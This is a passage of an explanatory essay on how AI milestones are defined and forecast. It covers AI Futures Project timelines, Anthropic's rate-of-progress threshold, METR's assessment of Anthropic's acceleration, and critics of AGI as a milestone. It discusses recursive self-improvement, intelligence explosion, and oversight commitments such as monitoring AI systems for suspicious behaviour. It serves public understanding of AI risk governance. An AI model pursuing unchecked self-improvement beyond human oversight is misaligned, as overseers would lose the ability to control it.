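The Automated Coder was the AI Futures Project's main milestone for most of the year, and its expected date kept moving closer. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported the first large shift, and a second update followed in August.

| Median date for the AC | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | not given |
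| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | not given |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The April change came mostly from faster progress in agentic coding, where AI does programming tasks by itself. Expected dates for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. The group also compared actual progress with *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised that estimate to about 75% in July.

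Until August the forecasts relied on time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete, although nobody knew which horizon would correspond to an AC. Lifland and colleagues then added two methods, one based on company revenue and another, which they preferred, based on coding uplift. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an AC at 20. On those estimates, the excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and puts the arrival of an AC in May 2028.

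The result depends heavily on the starting figure, and estimates of it varied widely. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the date to about May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to about September 2027.

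In November the group switched its main forecast to the SAR and moved the date much earlier. Lifland and colleagues now all expect the SAR in 2027, unless someone substantially slows development on purpose, and give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The change is larger than it looks, because every SAR is also an AC, and in August Lifland's median for that easier milestone was January 2030. The main reason for the change was METR's assessment that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, largely because of AI.

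| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in self-reported labour uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extend the shift of Anthropic's research tasks to higher automation levels | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving AI software | some time in 2027 |
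| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The six methods agree to within about a year and a half, but much of their data comes from one company, which makes the agreement less reassuring. The last method also relies on model runs that the model's builders had thought very unlikely, because it keeps only those that match METR's estimate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance to as much acceleration as that estimate implies. The builders looked for what had gone wrong with the model and reached no strong conclusion.

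Critics have mostly attacked the step from the SAR to TED-AI. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research. They don't count against the view that, once that research is automated, AI will get stuck for lack of data from other fields. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a rival model in which the arrival date of TED-AI depends heavily on one assumption. The model separates judging whether a small experiment will work at large scale, which AI can practise because results come back, from judging whether a good score means anything in real use. If the second skill improves as fast as the first, TED-AI arrives in June 2027. If it improves at a sixth of the speed, TED-AI arrives in February 2029.

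Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

### An experiment nobody runs

No leading AI company will remove its researchers just to see how its work goes without them. Every claim that AI has or hasn't reached parity by this test is therefore a judgment about a hypothetical, usually made by people with a stake in the answer. Comparing AI with people task by task has problems too, but an evaluator can at least grade the results.

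The best reply is that half of the comparison can be observed. A company can estimate labour uplift by taking AI away from some of its engineers for a few weeks and measuring how much less they do. The AI Futures Project also prefers uplift to time horizons as a guide to the AC, because it is less uncertain about how much uplift would correspond to an AC.

But uplift compares what people produce with and without AI, so it doesn't directly measure what AI would produce without people. Suppose coding uplift reaches 20 and output rises in step with it. People alone would then produce 5% as much as people and AI together, so AI alone would need to produce only slightly more than 5% of that joint output to count as an AC. A company could prefer losing its engineers to losing its AI, and still lose more than nine tenths of its coding output by dismissing them. The AI Futures Project describes the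 AC as "full automation of coding", which suggests something much closer to Cotra's 25% rule.

Adequacy is even harder to observe. Cotra concedes that we won't easily know when AI first reaches it, because nobody would hand research over to AI that could barely manage it. She expects an ambiguous period for self-sufficient AI, in which AI does most of the research and development, many robots are in use, a few people still do occasional tasks, and it isn't clear how much the system needs them. A company could learn something by leaving one isolated project to agents for several months, since Cotra predicted in April that they would get stuck within weeks. But the agents would still start with code and ideas from people, and the advance Cotra had in mind might take years to appear.

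This weakness matters less for a forecaster than for a regulator. A forecaster can use adequacy as a point on a scale even if historians only date it later, but if a legal duty began at adequacy, nobody would know at the time that it had begun.

### Time to reorganise

Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs, and much of that knowledge isn't written down.

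Lee uses the example to question whether AI would have the knowledge it needs. It also shows a flaw in any test that removes people overnight. Replacement workers of equal ability would fail too, so the immediate loss measures both what the old staff knew about their workplace and what AI can't do. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more general AI could use textbooks and trial and error to work out the missing parts. Both take time, so the result depends on how much time the test allows.

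The same applies when a company loses its AI. Engineers who have spent a year letting AI write their code would struggle in the first week without it, but might have rebuilt their old habits by the sixth month. A company could therefore prefer losing its staff to losing its AI if it had to manage for a week, but prefer the reverse if it had a year to adapt. The AI Futures Project doesn't specify a period in the employer's choice it uses for the AC and the SAR, and neither does Cotra's 25% rule. The model's version of TED-AI does, allowing three months of preparation, although a different period could give a different answer.

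Whether AI counts as self-sufficient depends on how widely companies have deployed it, which Cotra regards as "a feature rather than a bug". Once AI can handle every part of its own production, she expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate, because those that do will work faster and more cheaply. Anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future, and she would rather make that disagreement explicit than hide it behind phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks".

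That is a good defence of the milestone as a way to find out what people believe, but a weaker defence of the dates. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay widespread adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years after the abilities exist. In April she estimated that the gap between adequacy and parity in AI research would also be a couple of years, so a forecaster who leaves out the time to reorganise could be wrong by a whole stage.

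## The view that the test is how fast progress goes

Some thresholds specify a pace of progress and leave open how AI brings it about, because a company can work out how fast its models are improving from test results it already has. Finding out by experiment whether AI can replace its researchers would require the researchers to stop working.

The case for using speed as the test starts from a worry, raised by Chan and colleagues, that AI could advance faster than society can respond. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. The danger comes from speed, and would be just as great whether AI had replaced all the researchers or only made each of them several times as productive. A government worried about speed therefore doesn't need to settle which has happened.

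A rate threshold also covers cases that a removal test misses, such as a laboratory that doubles its rate of progress while people still check everything. METR raised this point about Anthropic's February 2026 argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI R&D substantially before automating all of it.

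People can use a speed threshold without defining human-level performance, but they have to choose a measure of capability and an earlier period to compare with. They also have to separate AI's contribution from everything else that speeds up research.

### The companies' rate thresholds

The most detailed threshold based on the speed of progress is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The threshold concerns automated research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI R&D.

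Either of two conditions is enough to meet the threshold. The first is a removal test with a price limit: Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has several parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at double the baseline rate.
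- The new rate must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to AI R&D. It must also be double the fastest progress Anthropic has seen without them over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
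- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of baseline progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (nine times nine). If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient instead of three times. Anthropic therefore warns that doubling the rate would require much more than doubling researchers' productivity.

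An earlier version of the policy set the baseline as the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024, which Anthropic estimated at about 35-fold a year. Doubling that rate meant a gain of roughly a thousandfold in one year. The current version gives neither dates nor a figure. This lets Anthropic take account of what it has learned since 2024, but an outsider can't work out from the policy alone what pace would meet the threshold.

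Two rivals set comparable conditions in 2025. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for AI that improves itself, which a model reaches either by working as a superhuman research scientist or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that speed for several months. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework has a level for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress, and gives twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example. A company could therefore progress at well over double the earlier rate and still be far from meeting OpenAI's fivefold condition.

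Chan and colleagues found that existing mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use internally for AI R&D or don't specify which indicators the companies must report. They suggest that governments consider requiring standard figures on both the extent of automation and the pace of progress. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that regulators would have to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement.

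### When acceleration sustains itself

After the pace of progress doubles, it could level off or keep rising. According to Chan and colleagues, once AI does all of the research, the outcome depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better AI amounts to a larger and faster research workforce, which produces still better AI. Meanwhile, the easy ideas run out, so each further improvement takes more work.

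The balance between these forces is called the "returns to research effort", written *r*. If *r* is less than 1, diminishing returns dominate and progress fades. If *r* equals 1, progress continues at a steady rate. If *r* is greater than 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1. This last condition defines self-sustaining acceleration and, unlike Anthropic's definition, doesn't refer to any earlier period.

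*r* is usually defined as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of computers, so that doubling software efficiency doubles the research workforce. In the simplest model, each doubling of efficiency then takes about 11% less time than the one before if *r* is 1.2, and about 28% less if *r* is 1.9.

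Chan and colleagues take those two values from research on three subfields of AI, where the central estimates of *r* fall between them. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as AI models grow, and nobody knows whether they do. Estimates of *r* are very uncertain, and better ones would require companies to disclose how they divide their research spending among staff, computers for experiments and computers for running AI researchers. In September 2026 Chan and colleagues judged that the productivity gains from automation were not yet large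 enough to start an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

Doubling the pace is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for acceleration to sustain itself. A company could double its pace with new coding tools and then stay there. The feedback could also have begun already when progress is only a fifth faster than before. Anthropic addresses this by requiring that the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration, but this is the vaguest part of the definition and includes no value of *r* or any other number.

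### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out the first detailed outside test of a company's pace of progress between 12 August and 29 October 2026, and published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

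METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks with clear answers, so the pace on messier work could differ. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) left out that limit when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as last year.

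The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. In Epoch AI's table, Anthropic's best model scored about 127 in February 2024 and about 146 in September 2025, a rise of 12 or 13 points a year. AECI may not match that scale exactly, but METR used it in the same way, by fitting a line to the scores and comparing its slope before and after October 2025.

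METR estimated that the slope had become 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

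The interval reflects noise in the scores, and the wider range the analysts' choices. A factor of two lies well inside both, so this evidence can support the claim that progress sped up, but it can't show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. AI probably contributed less to the initial speed-up in late 2025, which other factors also influenced. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence on the cause. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

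Much of the argument for these conclusions is missing from the public version. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

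Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that the case METR was allowed to publish is weaker than the one it saw. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) That is a reasonable inference about what persuaded METR's staff. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it, so publishing it might not have settled the disagreement.

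### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had been assessing its own progress throughout the year, at first with much weaker evidence. Its February risk report relied partly on a survey of staff who used Claude. In its review, METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and recommended adding evidence that would give earlier warning.

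The August risk report used such leading indicators. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that the speed-up during 2025 had other causes, though it believed AI had been a key factor in keeping the faster trend going.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

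Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because the threshold is exactly 2, and it has no practical importance for anyone outside the company. METR was also cautious in its view that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

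### The dispute over whether Anthropic had doubled its pace

Cotra concluded in November that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Cotra's argument is that METR found progress about twice as fast as before and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Cotra summarizes the policy as comparing the current pace of progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The policy also requires a comparison with the rate Anthropic would expect today without significant help from AI, and METR's central figures don't meet that requirement.

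Suppose the pace of progress is twice the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the other causes would still make progress 1.2 times as fast as it used to be, so the actual pace is only about 1.7 times what it would be without AI. With AI's share still at 80%, the pace would have to reach almost 2.7 times the old one to be double what Anthropic could manage without AI. That is within the range METR considered possible, but far above its central estimate. Other ways of dividing an acceleration between its causes give somewhat different figures. Still, Anthropic can easily pass the attribution test, which only requires AI to account for a "substantial" part of the doubling, and fall short of double the pace it could manage without AI.

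The earlier period is also open to dispute. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index, from any company, started rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that companies began to train models to reason at length before answering. METR's baseline begins one month before that. The policy refers to the fastest progress "we've observed", which could include progress at other companies or only Anthropic's. If it includes other companies, Anthropic has to double a pace that had already almost doubled. The standard is easier to meet if only Anthropic's progress counts.

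After METR's assessment appeared, nostalgebraist proposed a rival explanation for the 2024 acceleration in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), which is that it came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year, but their progress sped up in late 2025, also by a factor of about two, and they overtook OpenAI's.

So each company had one doubling, at different times, and the best overall score did not start rising four times as fast. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to AI agents doing research, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. The usual explanation is large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. nostalgebraist asks why the same cause, arriving a year or so later, should not explain Anthropic's doubling.

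METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI helped start the acceleration, but it claims that AI now sustains the faster pace. However, OpenAI's progress also kept its faster pace after 2024 without much help from AI agents, so a lasting speedup alone doesn't show that AI is responsible. METR may have had better reasons, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted them. On the public evidence, nostalgebraist's explanation remains a serious one.

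Another possible cause is hiring. In *dprkay's Shortform*, another set of comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) reviewed METR's quotes from eleven Anthropic researchers. One named hiring as the biggest factor, and another named it as one of the two biggest. A third also favoured an explanation other than AI, but that explanation is redacted. dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers is growing by half or more each year.

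dprkay also redrew METR's graph under different assumptions. Anthropic's Mythos models belong to a larger and more capable family than the earlier Opus models, which could produce a single jump in the scores. A straight line fitted through a jump looks steeper than the underlying trend. When dprkay allowed for both a jump and a change of slope, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. The ratio was 1.69 when dprkay started the new trend ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to benefit from using the model.

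METR had rejected the idea of a jump with no change in slope. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's newer, unreleased models make that idea hard to sustain because they continue the steep trend. With public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a step up and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 |
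| Anthropic, Haiku system card | about 1.7 |
| METR, from one indicator in the private August report | 1.97 |
| METR, Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 |
| METR, all developers' models | 1.4 |
| dprkay, allowing for a jump with Mythos | 1.63 |
| dprkay, new trend starting ten weeks after early Mythos Preview | 1.69 |

dprkay's own conclusion is that the pace has recently reached about double, but that it was nearer one and a half times for much of 2026. That would fit the redrawn graphs as well as METR's overall judgment. It would also mean that a single average over the year hides an acceleration still under way.

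A point on the index also may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. If points are easier to gain near the top, steady progress will look like acceleration. dprkay suspects a bias towards straight lines, because people write new benchmarks in response to what models can do and companies train models in response to benchmarks. Anthropic's worked example avoids this problem by expressing progress as a multiple of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, but METR's main public estimate uses index points.

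All the estimates in the table point to some acceleration. Even the lowest is above the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times that, according to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted for the year. The public evidence that Anthropic's progress sped up is therefore strong. The evidence that it doubled is weaker, and the evidence that it would not have done so without AI is weaker still.

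### Meeting the threshold by expectation

While outsiders argued about the data, Anthropic changed its position in the documents it filed for selling shares to the public. Zinner compares three versions:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past. Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, but had not designated any current model as exceeding it. |
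| 10 November | It had met the threshold. |

The third version relies on Anthropic's expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on results from the models it already had. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model at the time, Anthropic had written that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. It added that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the system card judged one model, while the filing looked ahead to the company's future progress.

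The policy allows this, since Anthropic need only "observe or expect" a doubling. The wording is sensible because benchmark scores reflect research that has already been done, so a company that waited for a clear trend would adopt its safety measures after the work they were supposed to govern. Anthropic says it missed an earlier acceleration in this way.

But a rate threshold loses much of its appeal when it relies on expected progress. METR could check past scores, try other baselines and publish the range of results, but nobody outside Anthropic can do the same with the forecasts behind the November determination. METR saw some forecasts of future models' results, and Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing them. Anthropic has not told investors which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

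Anthropic's motives are hard to infer from the filings. In *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, 杨 (2026) observes of the 2 November version that such statements advertise Anthropic's technical strength while warning investors that safety limits could slow its business. Anthropic did the opposite of what critics of self-regulation might have expected, which was for a company to insist for as long as possible that it was below its own threshold.

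Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to fairly little, however. The company plans ambitious security research and wants to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and externally reviewed reports on its progress. The policy describes this list as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, with no additional plans. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry at this threshold, including strong evidence that even its own chief executive could not misuse the models to cause a catastrophe, but won't commit to following them alone.

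Anthropic also told investors on 2 November that it had no plans to let Claude design and build later models by itself without meaningful human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. According to 杨, the company was considering changing the policy to preserve human control. That change would add a limit on autonomy to the threshold, whose second condition does not specify how much of the work people still do.

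## The view that no threshold marks the change

The three views so far disagree about where to put the threshold. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that no threshold will mark the change. They made the case in two 2025 essays, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) and *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

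In "AGI is not a milestone," Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that it had exploded and because it changed the war and world politics at once. They expect AGI's arrival to be neither as unmistakable nor as immediate in its effects. They argue that if a company announced that it had built AGI, by whatever definition, businesses and governments would have no reason to act differently.

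They also don't think a better definition would help. If a definition refers to effects on the world, as OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" does, nobody can test for it in a laboratory. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on patients. If a definition refers to humanlike understanding inside the system, nobody knows how to observe it. If it refers to test scores, companies can raise the scores without making AI more useful.

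There are four distinct arguments for this position. Some are much stronger against one combined threshold than against separate tests of performance, speed and cost, and autonomy.

### Uneven ability

AI can be superhuman at one task and worse than a small child at another, which researchers call jaggedness. A single level of ability therefore describes a system poorly at both its best and worst tasks. The economist Tyler Cowen considered o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, to be AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this disagreement to jaggedness, and guess that each observer had a different field of work in mind.

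Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also doubts that AGI will be the next big breakthrough, because AI has "jagged intelligence". He still wants careful scientific evaluation of dangerous capabilities, which he thinks AI may already have. An evaluator can test whether AI helps people break into computers without judging how well it writes novels.

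This argument is therefore much weaker against separate thresholds than against a combined one, and Narayanan has moved toward separating them. In a conference keynote in July 2026, he split the usual milestone into four: AI that improves itself, AI with humanlike abilities, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argued that none of them implies any of the others.

Performance remains uneven even when tested separately from speed and autonomy. Unreliable, the cheap system, settles ten claims in a hundred wrongly. If it always fails on claims in foreign currencies, the insurer can send those to a clerk and automate the rest. If every claim has a one-in-ten chance of going wrong, clerks must check them all or the insurer must accept the mistakes. Narayanan's team found that none of the agent benchmarks it examined distinguished between these cases. A performance test can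 do so only if it defines its tasks narrowly and repeats them.

theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, replies that the unevenness may not last. Developers can pay people to record themselves doing whatever AI does badly, then add the recordings to the next training run. On this account the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human abilities. Perhaps it will, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects long before AI is humanlike in every respect.

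### Adoption takes longer than invention

The main argument against thresholds concerns adoption. Somebody has to turn a new model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change. Each stage can only go so fast, and better models don't remove the limits on the later ones. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*, quotes this example and disputes the claim that adoption lags by decades.

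If the lag is that long, forecasters can infer little about when the economy will change from the date AI reaches a given level of ability. But *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) described plans for an early warning system that would identify when AI agents had crossed "capability thresholds for transformative real-world impacts" in particular domains. It called such thresholds "necessary but not always sufficient". People who reject AGI as a milestone can apparently still find narrower thresholds useful.

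Narayanan went further in his keynote, saying that the economic potential is already there and "is not gated by capability", so that a couple of decades of adaptation would transform the economy even if models stopped improving. This seems too strong, because he lists reliability among the barriers, and reliability is at least partly a property of the AI system. An agent that an insurer could trust with house-fire claims would matter to that insurer, and it might well appear first in a laboratory.

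Tests of cost and autonomy come closer to measuring what slows adoption, since they include the price of the work and the time people spend checking it. But autonomy raises another difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is solving specified tasks correctly, from power, which depends on what people allow a system to do. They criticize Amodei's definition of powerful AI for mixing the two. Writing an extremely good novel shows capability, but ordering materials and directing experiments also require permission. People may be more willing to give that permission to a better model, but the decision is still theirs. An autonomy test therefore has to specify whether it measures what AI could complete if people let it, or what people actually let it do.

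The adoption lag should be shortest inside AI companies, which can use their own models for research without waiting for customers. Harmful uses may involve hardly any lag, because criminals don't have to reorganise a large institution first. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* explains that Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about jobs on slow adoption, but their argument about misuse on making society more resilient. The adoption argument therefore counts against using any ability threshold, combined or separate, to date a change in the economy, but it has much less force against a threshold for AI research or misuse.

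### Lines on a continuum

AI improves in small steps, and Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss the idea of "a presumed tipping point that we arbitrarily designate as AGI". Similarly, removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, even though removing enough grains does.

In the sorites paradox, heaps have vague boundaries, but they still exist. A spam filter clearly can't run a laboratory, but an AI clearly could if the laboratory's output held steady for years after all its staff had left. Forecasters can agree on both cases while disagreeing about everything in between, and a prediction that AI will advance from the first to the second by 2035 is still worth testing.

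Rules need a definite threshold even when the change is gradual, but lawmakers can choose one. For example, nothing special happens to a car at 50 kilometres an hour. Around that speed, each extra kilometre an hour adds about 4% to the energy the car carries into a crash. A speed limit of 50 still works because danger rises with speed and both drivers and police can measure speed well.

Anthropic's requirement of a doubled pace is arbitrary in the way a speed limit is, and a factor of 1.8 or 2.5 might have served as well. The problem is measuring the pace, since reasonable analyses of the same company disagreed widely about it. Regulators could allow for this by setting the limit low or by phasing in duties over a range. They would also need to know roughly how danger rises with the pace of progress, which is far less clear than how it rises with the speed of a car. Separate tests make measurement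 easier in part, because cost can be measured in dollars and supervision in minutes, but quality of work has no such natural unit.

One threshold may not be arbitrary. In a nuclear reactor, the chain reaction dies away if each fission causes slightly fewer than one more on average, and grows if it causes slightly more. Once AI does all AI research, the returns to research effort, *r*, have a similar dividing line at 1. If *r* were above 1, the bomb would be a better analogy than Narayanan and Kapoor think, though nobody could tell from a test score when *r* had crossed that line. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, believes that AI research will become fully automated, and that this would "cross a Rubicon into a nearly-impossible-to-forecast future". Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but doesn't expect this to lead to a fast takeoff.

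Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, trace the belief in a single transforming moment to the science fiction of the 1990s, but Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes the mathematician I. J. Good describing an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The belief's origin is little help in deciding whether *r* can exceed 1. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement can accelerate without limit, but concede that they could be wrong and that it could bring "some discontinuities in impact" even if wider adoption stayed slow.

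### Thresholds as targets

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This could happen to the "coffee test" for AGI, which people often attribute to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* A machine passes if it can enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Doing this without special preparation would require sight, dexterity and a good deal of common sense, but a company that wanted the publicity could build a robot designed only for this task.

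Narayanan and Kapoor make the same complaint about benchmarks, which they say encourage companies to build systems that beat the test without being useful. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* adds that tasks that are easier to benchmark tend to be less like the complex work of a profession. Making a threshold precise enough to check can therefore make it less relevant and easier to game.

Goodhart's law is a bigger problem for performance tests on published tasks than for cost and supervision measured in a customer's office. Evaluators can reduce the problem by keeping their questions secret and replacing them often. They can also choose a target that a company can hit only by doing what they care about. For example, if a developer tunes its system until insurers can dismiss their clerks without losing money, it has built what the threshold was meant to detect.

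A company can also reinterpret the threshold without changing its system. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in the AI Snake Oil essay that AI companies had enormous incentives to declare some future system AGI, because their valuations might depend on the promises they had made. OpenAI's original contract with Microsoft gave it a more direct motive. According to natlikethat, in *Why there is no AGI*, OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI on its own, so OpenAI stood to gain from a decision it controlled. About a week before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that Salvaggio puts at $1.4 trillion, it announced that it had met its own threshold. No public evidence shows that the sale influenced the finding, but outsiders can't rule that out while the forecasts behind the finding remain secret.

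Separate tests help only a little here. They leave less room for judgment than a single combined verdict, but a company can still advertise whichever test it passes. Letting someone outside the company decide, using criteria fixed in advance, would help more.

### What would count against the view

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological". They also say that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities advance quickly. That makes the view hard to refute with laboratory results. It could still be wrong, in which case they think it would probably be wrong "wholesale".

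They have made two predictions that results could contradict fairly directly. They say AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also accept that their claims about adoption will come under much more strain once agents cross capability thresholds in particular domains. Narayanan offers the whole framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for instance through AI that improves itself.

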